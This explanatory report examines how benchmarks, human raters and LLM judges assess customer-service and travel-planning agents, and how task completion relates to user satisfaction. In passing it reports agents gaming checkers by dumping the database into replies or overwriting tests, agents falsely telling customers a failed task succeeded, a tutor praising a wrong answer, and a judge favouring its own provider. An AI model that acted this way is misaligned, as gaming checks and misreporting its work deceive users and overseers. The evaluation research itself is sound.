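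New tasks have similar faults. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes an audit of the banking domain in which researchers replayed 2,572 failed runs against the stored answers. They found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the stored answer either contradicted the policy and the customer's instructions or depended on something they left open. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with emotional customers, researchers manually reviewed 580 newly generated tasks and found 101 that needed correction before release.

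Checker errors distort comparisons between task completion and satisfaction even when they favor no particular agent. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, half the tasks truly succeed. Customers are satisfied in 40 of the 50 successes and 10 of the 50 failures, so 20 percent of the satisfied customers had a failed task. If the checker misjudges ten successes and ten failures at random, it would be expected to score 16 of the 50 satisfied conversations as failures. The share rises to 32 percent, although no customer had a different experience. A study that reports a high share therefore needs to show that it tested the checker's accuracy.

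### Partial success, effort and honesty

Many airline tasks combine several requests, such as upgrading a ticket, changing the passenger's name and adding three bags. An agent that completes only two of the three fails, just like one that cancels the wrong reservation. The customer might be fairly content with two out of three, especially if the agent admits what it couldn't do. In the first DARPA trial, callers apparently gave credit for partial progress.

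Whether an agent passes depends mainly on a small share of its steps, the calls that change the database. In tests by Cuadron and colleagues, these calls made up only 14 to 18 percent of agents' steps. For three models, the researchers compared the number of calls in each run with the number in a successful reference run. Each additional mismatch in database-changing calls cut the odds of passing by 55 to 96 percent, while each additional mismatch in other calls, such as looking up a reservation, cut them by 1 to 19 percent. An agent can therefore make many needless searches while the customer waits, with little effect on its odds of passing.

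A developer can sometimes raise the pass rate by asking more of the customer. One safeguard in *SABER* stops the agent before every database change and asks the customer to confirm it, which happens in roughly one turn out of six. On the corrected airline tasks, this step raised Qwen3's pass rate from about 58 to 69 percent. A language model played the customer and confirmed as often as necessary. Real customers may welcome a check before an irreversible change or may resent repeated requests, but the pass rate doesn't measure their reaction.

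Speed is missing too. Sierra reports that some models in the banking domain were about as accurate as others but took nine times longer.

The score only partly reflects whether the agent is honest. If an agent wrongly books a flight for May 23 and tells the user it is for May 22, the database comparison catches the wrong booking, but the agent scores no worse than one that admits it failed. If an agent books the right flight but misstates the baggage rules, it passes unless those rules are part of the information the task requires it to give.

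### How experts and travelers judge plans that pass

Travel planning offers a direct test of what is left to judge once a plan has passed automatic checks. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the travel company Trip.com showed pairs of itineraries for the same request to 203 experts, with three experts judging each pair on a destination they knew. Both plans in each pair had already passed checks on format and common sense, including opening hours and the order of events, so a pass-or-fail score on those checks would have rated all 1,468 pairs as ties.

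On average, any two experts gave the same answer on 72 percent of the pairs of plans, and all three agreed on 59 percent. So people who know the destination can recognize differences between plans that pass, though taste clearly affects their answers.

Qu and colleagues then built a finer score from 13 weighted parts, including how densely the plan fills each day, how close together the stops are and how well it fits the traveler's preferences. They chose the weights that best reproduced the experts' choices. Among pairs with a clear winner, the score matched the experts' preference 60 percent of the time (margin of error 53 to 67 percent), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a score fitted to human judgments thus captured only some of what the experts cared about.

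Real users' requests also differ from those in TravelPlanner. Trip.com's planner received more than 300,000 requests in one month. Only 22 percent of users ticked detailed constraints, while 39 percent gave just a destination and a length of stay, and 38 percent wrote a request in their own words. Qu and colleagues tested two solvers of the kind that did so well on TravelPlanner. The solvers produced correctly formatted plans for only 13 and 2 percent of the free-form requests, because they treated vague wishes as strict rules.

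*TripTailor* compares generated plans with itineraries from travel agencies. Its rules cover matters such as budget, meal prices and the length of visits, and a plan that meets them all can then go on to be judged against a real itinerary for the same request:

| Planner | Met all the rules | Met all the rules and beat the real itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step procedure with GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 16.2% |
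| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| o1-mini | 18.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 7.8% |

GPT-4o's plans met the rules about 1.5 times as often as DeepSeek-V3's, but the two models' plans beat the real itinerary equally often. Among the plans that met the rules, roughly a quarter of those from the step-by-step procedure beat the real itinerary, compared with more than half of those from DeepSeek-V3. The rules also missed long distances between stops, which averaged more than 17 kilometers in plans from the three models without the procedure, compared with 7 in the real itineraries. However, language models, not travelers, judged which itinerary was better, and one of them had learned from pairs of real itineraries in which the better one was defined as the one that belonged to the request. The results suggest that meeting the rules is different from pleasing people, but they don't directly measure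 whether the plans pleased people.

Ratings from people also have limits, because someone can be pleased with an itinerary without knowing that a cheaper flight left an hour later. *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024) asked people to rate how well an itinerary satisfied the request, as well as its value and efficiency. It didn't ask whether the itinerary was the best available, because participants explained that finding out would take hours of comparing options. The system's satisfaction score was 40, which is the percentage of people who gave it 5 out of 5 minus the percentage who gave it 3 or less.

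### The case for strict checkers

A friendly message can hide a wrong booking from the customer. Automatic checkers are worth keeping partly because their database comparison ignores the message and can still catch the error. Sierra defends its banking tasks the same way, saying success depends on making the right updates, not on how convincing the conversation sounds.

A checker also scores consistently, unlike raters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying reliability because comparing databases removes subjectivity from scoring. Measures such as pass^k make sense only if the same result always gets the same score. They also need many conversations. Running 50 tasks eight times each produces 400 per agent, which a program can score at almost no cost. When somebody finds a wrong reference answer, correcting it once fixes every future test, and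 researchers can rescore old runs if they have kept the records.

An agent can sometimes pass a checker without completing the task. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a few τ-bench tasks by including the whole database in its reply, because the reply would then contain the expected text. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100 percent without solving any task by overwriting the tests. Developers can fix such loopholes once they know about them, but a rater's preference for confident prose is harder to remove.

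Qu and colleagues trained a travel planner with strict rules, leaving out every part of their score that needed a language model's opinion so that the planner wouldn't learn to exploit the judge. Before training, experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan to the planner's in 70 percent of comparisons between plans that both passed the basic checks. After training, the figure was 48 percent. In live use, travelers accepted 16 percent of the new planner's itineraries, compared with 7 percent for the commercial model it replaced. The two models differed in more than their training, so this improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rules. The rules also went well beyond pass or fail, rewarding qualities such as sensible routes and pacing. Still, optimizing for things a program could check produced plans that people liked better. Travelers still turned down most of the new planner's itineraries, although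 about 80 percent of its itineraries passed the basic checks on the benchmark's simpler requests.

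## A preference experiment on completion and the phases of the interaction

Trip.com's experts could tell apart itineraries that had passed the same basic checks, but their choices don't show how much passing matters. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of completing the task from that of behaving well along the way. They picked two agents that completed the same number of tasks but differed in conduct, and two that had the same overall score but completed different numbers of tasks. Then they asked people which conversations they preferred.

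*AURA* (Agent-User inteRaction Assessment), which first circulated as PIPA, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. It hypothesizes that improving task completion alone won't maximize user satisfaction, because users interact with the agent throughout the process and don't just receive a result.

### Five scores for one conversation

The framework starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who sees only part of the situation. A booking agent, for example, has to ask what the customer wants and call tools to find out what the airline has on file. Kim and colleagues turn the parts of this model into four phase scores, each for a stage of the agent's work, and a fifth score for task completion.

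State consistency (S) concerns the steps between a customer's message and the agent's reply, including written reasoning and tool calls. An LLM judge gives each step a score of 1 if it fits the request and everything before it, and 0 if it contains any error. In one failure shown by Kim and colleagues, a customer asks how many T-shirt options a store has. The agent correctly reasons that it should list the store's products, but then looks up an order.

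Tool efficiency (A, for action) falls when the agent wastes calls. One agent tried to book a flight with a made-up credit card number before asking how the customer wanted to pay, and the booking system returned an error.

For observation alignment (O), the judge checks each reply against the request and the facts established so far. One agent failed this check when a customer asked for a refund to a certificate and the agent replied that the money had gone to a gift card.

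Policy alignment (P) measures whether the agent followed the company's rules. If the agent breaks a rule even once, it scores 0 for that rule. One agent broke a rule by discussing New York's airports with a customer before asking for a user ID.

Averaging the judge's ones and zeros, and counting every tool call that returns an error as wasted, gives these formulas for one conversation:

S = steps without errors ÷ all steps

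A = tool calls that succeed ÷ all tool calls

O = replies without errors ÷ all replies

P = rules never broken ÷ all rules

R = 1 if the checker passes the task, 0 if it doesn't

Average = (S + A + O + P + R) / 5

Over many tasks, R becomes the completion rate.

Take the customer who wants to move her flight from May 20 to May 22, and suppose the agent makes five tool calls:

| Tool call | Result |
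|---|---|
| Look up the reservation under a guessed ID | Error |
| Look up the reservation under the ID she gives | Success |
| Search for flights on May 22 | Success |
| Change the flight, charging a card that isn't on file | Error |
| Change the flight, charging the card she names | Success |

Three of the five calls succeed, so tool efficiency is 0.60. If the agent also writes down five thoughts, it takes ten steps. The judge faults only the two failed calls, so state consistency is 0.80. One of the agent's six replies gives a wrong departure time, so observation alignment is 0.83. The agent follows four of five rules but never waits for the user's explicit yes, so policy alignment is 0.80. The user ends up on the right flight, so completion is 1 and the average of the five scores is 0.81. If the agent had booked May 23 with the same phase scores, completion would have been 0 and the average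 0.61.

The customer would notice little of this beyond the wrong departure time, and she might even like not having to confirm.

### Nine agents, now old

Kim and colleagues scored nine agents on TravelPlanner and τ-bench. Five used proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and four used open ones (Mistral Large, Mixtral, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5). Newer models do much better. Two of the nine agents passed 26 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, while GPT-5.2 passed 51.6 percent of the original 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*.

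On TravelPlanner, most of the nine agents completed no tasks, but their phase scores differed, so those scores could show a developer where each agent was weak when the completion rate couldn't. Qwen2.5 completed 38 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks, the most of any open model, but scored worse than other models on the phases.

The agents also differed in how much conversation they needed. This table gives the lowest and highest averages over τ-bench's two domains. A hidden step is something the agent does within a turn without the user seeing it.

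| Agent | Turns per conversation | Hidden steps per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.0 to 6.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 to 7.7 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.4 to 8.0 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5 to 8.7 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Mistral Large | 8.5 to 12.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.1 to 18.7 | Below 0.1 |

Kim and colleagues observe that competitive agents such as Claude and Llama did more work inside each turn and needed fewer turns. Qwen2.5 needed more than twice as many turns as Llama, which might well lower a customer's satisfaction however many tasks it completed. But some of Qwen2.5's tool calls may have been counted as turns, since an agent can hardly pass 38 percent of retail tasks with less than one hidden step per conversation. A short conversation isn't always a good sign either. Gemini's conversations were short, but it completed only 15 percent of the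 retail tasks.

### Sixteen people choose between conversations

Sixteen graduate-level raters each read six pairs of conversations, three from the airline domain and three from retail. Both conversations in a pair came from the same scenario, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The raters saw the customer's goal but not the names of the models. For each pair, they chose the conversation that was more satisfying from the user's perspective, or "no preference", and wrote a short reason.

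The last column of this table removes completion from the average, which leaves the mean of the four phase scores:

| Domain | Agent | Completion | Average of all five scores | Average of the four phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o mini (preferred) | 0.26 | 0.64 | about 0.74 |
| Airline | Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.56 | about 0.64 |
| Retail | Llama 3.3 (preferred) | 0.36 | 0.64 | about 0.71 |
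| Retail | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.64 | about 0.76 |

Raters preferred the agent with the higher average when completion was equal, and the agent that completed more when the averages were equal. Both results were statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning votes this lopsided would be unlikely if raters had no real preference. If each of the 48 votes in a comparison had gone to one of the two agents, the winner would have needed at least 32 to reach that threshold.

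Kim and colleagues sorted the written reasons into categories. Conciseness and task completion came up most often, and coherent, natural replies also mattered. None of the five scores measures conciseness directly. Observation alignment penalizes irrelevant information, but an agent can give only relevant information and still take too long. A later framework, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), comes closer to measuring conciseness because it scores how efficiently an agent uses its turns and how far it gets through the task's subgoals.

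The raters may not have thought of these reasons unprompted. Their instructions mentioned smooth, coherent dialogue and task completion as grounds for satisfaction, and the sample reasons included recommending the wrong items and giving unnecessary information.

### Equal completion rates, unequal pairs

GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large completed the same share of airline tasks, but a rater compared one conversation with another, and in any given pair one agent might have succeeded while the other failed. Suppose the two agents' successes were independent. The chance that exactly one of them completed a task would be 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or 38 percent. The same calculation for the retail agents, and for two imaginary agents that each complete 83 percent of their tasks, gives:

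| Outcome of the pair | Airline (26% and 26%) | Retail (36% and 15%) | Two agents at 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both completed | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Only the first agent completed | 19% | 31% | 14% |
| Only the second agent completed | 19% | 10% | 14% |
| Both failed | 55% | 54% | 3% |

The true share of mixed pairs was probably lower, because agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks. In a large sample, mixed pairs would also favor the two airline agents equally often. But 48 different pairs would include only about 18 mixed ones, and chance alone would split those 12 to 6 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. The risk of an uneven split is greater if all 16 people read the same three pairs, which Kim and colleagues describe only as randomly sampled. A single lucky success could then have swayed a third of the votes. Choosing only pairs with the same outcome, or counting votes separately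 for each kind of pair, would remove the problem.

In more than half of the airline pairs in the table, raters would have been choosing between two agents that had both failed. Developers could learn from those pairs which failures people mind least, but they would learn less about whether a customer who got the right flight cares how the agent went about it. That question has become more important as agents have improved. The best agent on Princeton's cleaned-up airline tasks passes 83 percent of them. Two agents with that pass rate would both succeed in about 69 percent of pairs, where raters would have little except the agents' conduct to choose on.

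The 26 percent figure is a weak measure of success because so many of the airline tasks are faulty. The tasks Princeton excludes include some whose stored answers have wrong passenger details and some whose dates are in the past, which makes the request impossible. The corrections by Cuadron and colleagues raised some models' scores far more than others, so two agents that tie on the faulty version may not tie on a corrected one. Both agents that Kim and colleagues matched also scored lower than the agent that returns empty replies, which scored 38 percent.

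The airline result is still useful, because raters did prefer the agent with better phase scores, and the average gap between the agents on those scores was fairly large, at about 0.10. But the matching completion rates are weaker evidence than they appear that the two agents were equally successful in reality.

### Completion against conduct in the retail pairs

Completion is one of the five scores in the average, so if two agents have the same average, the one that completes more tasks must score lower on the four phases overall. Llama and Gemini had equal averages, but Llama completed 21 percentage points more retail tasks. Its four phase scores must therefore add up to 0.21 less than Gemini's, or about 0.05 less per phase on average, yet the raters preferred Llama.

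This is the only comparison in the study in which one agent scored higher on completion and the other scored higher on conduct, and the raters preferred the one with higher completion. It's also more reliable than the airline comparison, since fewer retail tasks call for a refusal or have vague instructions. However, the preferred agent led by 0.21 in completion and trailed by an average of only 0.05 per phase in conduct, and the study doesn't show which agent raters would have preferred with a smaller lead or a larger deficit.

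Kim and colleagues take their study as support for using the phase scores as a proxy for human preferences. The retail votes show a limit to this proxy: the two agents tied on the average of the five scores, but people preferred one of them. Weighting the scores equally apparently undervalues completion. Estimating the weights from people's ratings, as PARADISE does, would suit these scores better, but it would take far more than 96 votes.

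The paper also concludes that stage-specific scores often correlate more strongly with the user's experience than completion does. Neither comparison tests this. Completion was the same for both airline agents, so it couldn't predict which one people would prefer. In retail, completion predicted the winner, while the phase scores favored the other agent. The votes support the more modest conclusion that people care about both completion and conduct. A developer who measured only one of them would have missed a preference that the other predicted.

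### How much 48 votes can show

The significance test treats the 48 votes in each comparison as if 48 different people had cast them. In fact 16 people cast three each, and someone who dislikes long messages will probably vote against the wordier agent every time. Repeated votes from one person therefore carry less information than votes from three people. A standard correction is:

Effective number of votes = 48 / (1 + 2r)

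where r is the correlation between two votes by the same person. If r were 0.3, the 48 votes would be worth about 30. A two-thirds majority, which is just enough for significance among 48 independent votes, would then have a p-value of about 0.10. If everyone read the same three pairs, votes on the same pair would be correlated too. With 16 votes per pair and the same r of 0.3, the denominator becomes 1 + 15r and the effective number drops to about nine.

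Kim and colleagues also excluded the "no preference" votes from the test. Suppose 20 raters choose one agent, 8 choose the other and 20 have no preference. The result would be significant among the 28 who chose, although only 42 percent of all votes went to the winner. For a company deciding whether to replace its agent, the 20 who had no preference also matter.

Each comparison involved only two agents, which limits the result more than the number of raters does. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large differ in wording, length and many other ways that the phase scores don't capture, and raters may have preferred GPT-4o mini for any of these differences. A hundred more raters would make that preference more certain but wouldn't show that the phase scores were the reason for it. To show that, the experiment would need many pairs of agents, or one agent that the researchers had deliberately made worse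 at a single phase.

### Customers who ignored their instructions

A language model played the customer in each of these conversations. Kim and colleagues checked 50 airline conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer departed from its instructions in 11 of them (22 percent). If the conversations the raters read had the same error rate, and errors in the two conversations of a pair were independent, about 39 percent of airline pairs would contain at least one such error.

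Some simulated customers were too passive. One asked for particular seats, but the agent ignored the request and read back the booking without mentioning them. The customer confirmed it without complaint. A real passenger would probably have objected, so the interaction seems smoother in the transcript than it would have felt to a real passenger.

Others contradicted their instructions. One customer, who was supposed not to remember a reservation number, said so at first but invented several numbers when the agent insisted. Another was told to use a different form of payment if the cost went above $100, but didn't. Some customers left things out, such as one who never asked for extra baggage even when the agent offered more help. Others were confused and didn't realize, for instance, that the name in their instructions was also their user ID.

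Kim and colleagues note that these lapses don't always cause a task to fail. When they do, the agent may not be at fault. If the customer never mentions the baggage, the agent can do everything it was asked and still leave the database different from the stored answer. A rater who saw only what the customer said would find nothing wrong, so this would be another conversation rated as satisfying even though the task failed.

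The choice of simulator may also affect completion rates. Mistral Large passed 26 percent of airline tasks when GPT-4o played the customer. In a later experiment, a compressed version of Mistral Large passed 36 percent with Llama as the customer. The change in the agent or in the number of runs may explain some of the difference, but a tie that Kim and colleagues found with one simulated customer might not appear with another.

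### Combining two agents

If agents are strong at different phases, a developer might get the best of both by dividing the work. Kim and colleagues tried this on the airline tasks with Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large. One model interpreted the request and called the tools, and another wrote the replies. They ran each combination five times, with Llama as the customer:

| Interprets and calls tools | Writes replies | Completion | Average of the four phases | Average of all five scores |
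|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 26.3% | 0.72 | 0.628 |
| Llama | Qwen | 27.2% | 0.72 | 0.634 |
| Llama | Mistral | 23.8% | 0.70 | 0.606 |
| Qwen | Llama | 36.1% | 0.69 | 0.624 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 32.9% | 0.70 | 0.628 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 33.6% | 0.68 | 0.609 |
| Mistral | Llama | 33.3% | 0.65 | 0.587 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 36.7% | 0.68 | 0.615 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 35.8% | 0.67 | 0.605 |

Kim and colleagues highlight the combination in which Qwen interprets and Llama writes the replies. It completed 10 percentage points more tasks than Llama alone, but the average of the four phase scores fell from 0.72 to 0.69, so the average of all five scores barely changed. State consistency fell most, from 0.46 to 0.40, while tool efficiency hardly changed. Judging by the retail votes, people might accept lower phase scores in exchange for more completed tasks, but raters were not shown these conversations.

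In another setup, all three models proposed every step and the judge picked the best proposal. This completed 33.4 percent of tasks with an average of 0.632. It wasn't the best on either measure but did fairly well on both.

Across the nine combinations, completion and the average of the four phase scores have a correlation of about −0.66, so combinations that completed more tended to score worse on the phases. Nine overlapping combinations of three models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a developer can't assume completion and phase scores will improve together. Choosing an agent by its phase scores could mean choosing one that completes less.

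Most of the pattern comes from Llama. When it did the interpreting, the agents completed about 26 percent of tasks on average, compared with 34 percent for Qwen and 35 percent for Mistral. Yet Llama's combinations had the highest average score for state consistency, which rates the agent's reasoning and tool calls, at 0.45 compared with 0.41 and 0.42 for the other two. Llama was also the judge that assigned those scores, so it may have favored reasoning that resembled its own. Alternatively, it may have followed requests more carefully and then made a mistake at the decisive call. Kim and colleagues chose Llama as judge because it did better than GPT-4o mini in a preliminary test, but they also found that an LLM judge missed many of the simulated customers' errors that people caught.

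The same judge scored Llama against Gemini for the retail comparison. If it scored its own model too high, Llama's conduct was worse than its phase scores indicate, and the raters overlooked even more poor conduct when they favored the agent that completed more tasks.

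## Blind ratings of transcripts set against checked outcomes

The raters who compared conversations for Kim and colleagues knew what each customer wanted. Bodhwani and colleagues, at Amazon, showed their raters only the messages a customer would have seen. Three raters read 150 conversations and scored each one from 1 to 7. The researchers told them to rate the feeling of being served, "not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving the problem.

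In one retail conversation, a simulated customer asks how many T-shirt options the shop has and wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a small purple V-neck. The agent answers the question and reports that both changes went through. The raters gave the conversation 5.5 on average, but the checker marked it as failed because the agent had left a pending order unchanged.

The ratings are part of a larger test of a common shortcut. Instead of surveying customers, a company can have simulated customers talk to each version of its agent, have an LLM judge score the conversations, and release the version with the highest score. Bodhwani and colleagues compared such scores with task completion in about 3,700 conversations on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, using 25 configurations of 13 language models from six providers as agents. They used two kinds of LLM judge. The "supervisor"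 was given the tool calls and the customer's goal, and the "shopper" was given only the visible messages.

### Satisfied conversations failed as often as the rest

A conversation counted as satisfying if its average human rating was at least 5. The reported totals give this table:

| Human rating | Task failed | Task completed | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 40 | 57.5% |
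| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 110 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 150 | 57.3% |

The 57.5 percent failure rate among highly rated transcripts is almost exactly the base rate in the last row. If high ratings had been even a weak sign of success, the failure rate among them would have been lower. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore call satisfaction uninformative and not merely weak.

The result is similar across the full range of ratings. The AUC was 0.44, so a completed conversation was rated higher than a failed one slightly less than half the time, and the correlation between rating and success was −0.147. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

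Forty satisfying conversations are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 42 to 71 percent, so we can't rule out from the table alone that satisfying conversations fail noticeably less often. The correlation is stronger evidence because it uses all 150 conversations. Its interval is about −0.30 to 0.01, well below the 0.42 that Sauro and Lewis found for single attempts at a task with ordinary software.

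The raters also scored four other qualities, with similar results:

| Quality | Correlation with success | Failure rate among conversations scoring 5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.15 | 57.5% |
| Respect and tone | −0.12 | 63.6% |
| Clarity | 0.09 | 56.5% |
| Perceived helpfulness | −0.13 | 63.3% |
| Would return | −0.17 | 61.7% |

The five scores rose and fell together, so they mostly measured one general impression of the conversation and are not five independent confirmations. Still, a company couldn't have fixed the problem by asking about helpfulness instead of satisfaction.

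### One model, deliberately impaired

The 150 conversations appear to come from a separate set of 720, not from the 25 agents. In that set, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran under 12 settings. Eight left it working more or less normally. The other four capped the length of each output (counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words), the number of steps, or both:

| Setting | Tasks completed | Supervisor judge | Shopper judge | Human raters |
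|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working settings, on average | 65% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| At most 96 tokens per output | 20% | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| At most 6 steps | 0% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| At most 48 tokens, stops at first error | 0% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| At most 72 tokens and 12 steps | 2% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Completion fell from 66 percent in the best settings to 5 percent in the impaired ones, while the paper describes satisfaction as nearly flat. That description fits the shopper judge's ratings better than those of the human raters, who marked down three of the four impaired agents by a point or more. The exception was the agent limited to six steps, which completed no tasks but got one of the highest human ratings of all 12 settings. Its messages read well until it stopped, whereas a tight output limit can cut a message off mid-sentence.

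If the 150 conversations were split about evenly among the settings, more than half the failures came from the impaired agents. Ordinary agents rarely fail the way these did. Among the 25 agents, only 3.5 percent of failures were conversations cut short, and the rest ended normally with the wrong result.

The impaired agents also make the overall correlation harder to explain. They failed nearly every task and mostly got low ratings, which alone would produce a positive correlation between success and satisfaction. The correlation across all 150 conversations is slightly negative, so failures under the eight working settings must have received higher ratings than successes. With equal numbers of conversations per setting, the averages imply ratings of roughly 4.6 for those failures and 3.9 for those successes.

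Policy refusals could make failures look better than successes, whereas an agent's false report of success could only make a failure look as good as a success. When the rules require a refusal, an agent that refuses passes but disappoints the customer. Breaking the rules to grant the request would please the customer but fail the task. More than a third of the original airline tasks call for leaving the database unchanged, and 65 of the 150 conversations were about airlines. Rating refusals separately would test this explanation. If it's right, the near-zero correlation combines two opposite effects, and a different mix of agents and tasks could push it either way.

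The sample also affects the headline percentage. Bodhwani and colleagues chose a stratified sample, with planned shares of different kinds of conversation, and it had far more failures than a good agent would produce. If an agent failed 10 percent of its tasks and ratings were unrelated to outcomes, about 10 percent of its satisfied customers would have a failed task, rather than 57 percent. Checker errors also count as failures here, which would weaken any real link between ratings and outcomes.

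The simulated customers also varied, each following one of six personalities, such as cooperative, terse or distracted. Agents completed 38 percent of tasks for both the anxious customers and the skeptical negotiators, but the shopper judge's average satisfaction ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points. Across all six personalities, the averages ranged from 3.5 to 5.4. A low score may therefore reflect a hard-to-please customer, and this variation can hide an effect of completion. Comparing completed and failed tasks within each personality would reduce the problem.

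### Learners who rated their own tutors

The three raters had no order or refund of their own at stake, and people in that position can misjudge how a user felt. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 conversations in which the user's and outside raters' scores differed by at least two points. They disagreed mainly because users and raters had different amounts of patience with long or short answers. The raters also missed some things that annoyed users, such as impolite or outdated replies.

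A second dataset avoids this objection because the raters were the users. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), people chose a math problem, worked on it with an AI tutor, submitted an answer and rated the tutor out of 10. The conversations usually took more than 20 minutes. Bodhwani and colleagues examined 50 of them, of which 31 had a rating of 8 or higher. In 12 of those 31 (38.7 percent), the answer was wrong. One learner gave a 10 to a tutor that had congratulated them on an answer of 165, although the tutor's own working led to 330.

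The paper compares the 38.7 percent with a 20 percent ceiling, the most it would accept from a check used to approve a release. This shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but whether the ratings carry any information depends on the base rate, which the paper doesn't give for these 50 conversations. Dou and colleagues' figures for 427 conversations in the full dataset imply that learners got about 34 percent of the problems wrong. Highly rated tutoring therefore seems to have failed about as often as tutoring in general, though with only 31 cases, the margin of error around the 38.7 percent runs from 24 to 56 percent.

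These learners had put in effort, so indifference can't explain their ratings. But they shared the transcript raters' other limitation, because someone who needs a tutor for a problem may not recognize a wrong answer. The outcome also depended partly on the learners, who could make a mistake on the last step even with a good tutor.

### What a judge can see

The two LLM judges scored the 25 agents' conversations very differently. Of all those conversations, 40.2 percent failed.

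| Judge | Failure rate among conversations it scored highly | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper, with only the visible messages | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Supervisor, with tool calls and the customer's goal | 20.0% | 0.73 |

The risk of failure was half as high when the supervisor gave a high score. The shopper's scores predicted failure no better than chance across the whole scale, although failures were somewhat less common than average among its high scores. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it receives, not on how capable it is.

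Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence each judge saw, though, because the two judges also answered different questions. The supervisor was told to put following policy and resolving the task first, while the shopper was asked how the conversation felt. Asking a judge that saw only the messages whether the task succeeded would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in questions.

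Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 τ²-bench conversations with eight families of newer models. In 45 percent of the airline failures and 47 percent of the retail ones, the agent claimed in its last message that it had done what the customer asked. In telecom, where the customer can test the phone, the figure was only 3 percent. A program sorted the messages by their wording, and its labels matched a person's in about 92 percent of the cases checked. Such false claims help explain why people who see only the messages are satisfied with failed tasks.

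Advani then had five language models judge whether the agent had completed the task, usually showing them the full record. At best, they distinguished false claims of success from real successes with an AUC of 0.64, and adding the benchmark's description of the correct outcome didn't improve on that. The models tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success. A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false claims reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

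The 0.64 doesn't contradict the supervisor's 0.73, because Advani set a harder test. The supervisor also got credit for spotting failures that the agent had openly admitted. It still gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although it could see every tool call. The agent had made 12 of the 13 calls correctly and left one out, which is easy to overlook.

Some false claims are easier to catch. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an LLM judge could generally tell from the tool calls when an agent had wrongly claimed success. In one case, the agent's email said a handbook was attached, but the call that sent it included no attachment. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge sometimes needs to look outside the record, for instance by querying the database. A judge that looked up the reservation would see May 23, regardless of what the agent had told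 the customer.

### Choosing between agents

The judges' scores were much more useful when averaged over many conversations. The supervisor's ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by completion rate, and at 0.93 when a different language model played the customers. The supervisor looks for resolved tasks, so these correlations don't show that satisfaction ranks agents equally well.

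The shopper's ratings are closer to a measure of satisfaction, and the paper's averages for each agent give them a rank correlation of about 0.84 with task completion. The shopper couldn't tell completed conversations from failed ones, but it still ranked agents fairly well. The weakest models completed few tasks and also made a poor impression. Since the shopper did well across agents but no better than chance across conversations, it must on average have rated successes lower than failures by the same agent. The human ratings suggest the same reversal.

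Much of the 0.84 comes from the gap between weak and strong models. Among the 15 agents that completed more than half of their tasks, completion ranged from 51 to 87 percent, but the shopper's average satisfaction ranged only from 5.5 to 6.0. Mistral Large 3 completed 54 percent of its tasks and DeepSeek V3.2 completed 78 percent, yet their satisfaction averages were 5.63 and 5.62.

Even the supervisor was unreliable at comparing similar agents, which is the choice companies usually face. When two agents' completion rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it preferred the one that completed less in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31 percent. The margin of error on that rate runs from 12 to 50 percent, and guessing would be wrong half the time. For larger differences, the supervisor was wrong in 2 of 211 pairs. Averaging four judges didn't help, since they tended to make the same mistakes. When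 the judge was allowed to skip pairs with very close scores, the error rate fell to about 15 percent, but it ranked only a third to a half of the pairs within 10 points.

Some of these "wrong" choices may be right, because most agents' completion rates have a standard error of 3 or 4 points and a small lead can be due to chance. When a choice between two such agents is wrong, the chosen agent's completion rate is by definition less than 10 points below the other's.

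Bodhwani and colleagues advise companies to check both satisfaction and completion before a release rather than substitute one for the other. They recommend running a benchmark with checked outcomes whenever the judge, the simulator or the set of candidates changes, or when the candidates are very close, and using the cheaper LLM judge at other times. They also recommend a judge from a different provider than the agent, because Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents by 0.75 points compared with GPT-5.5's scores.

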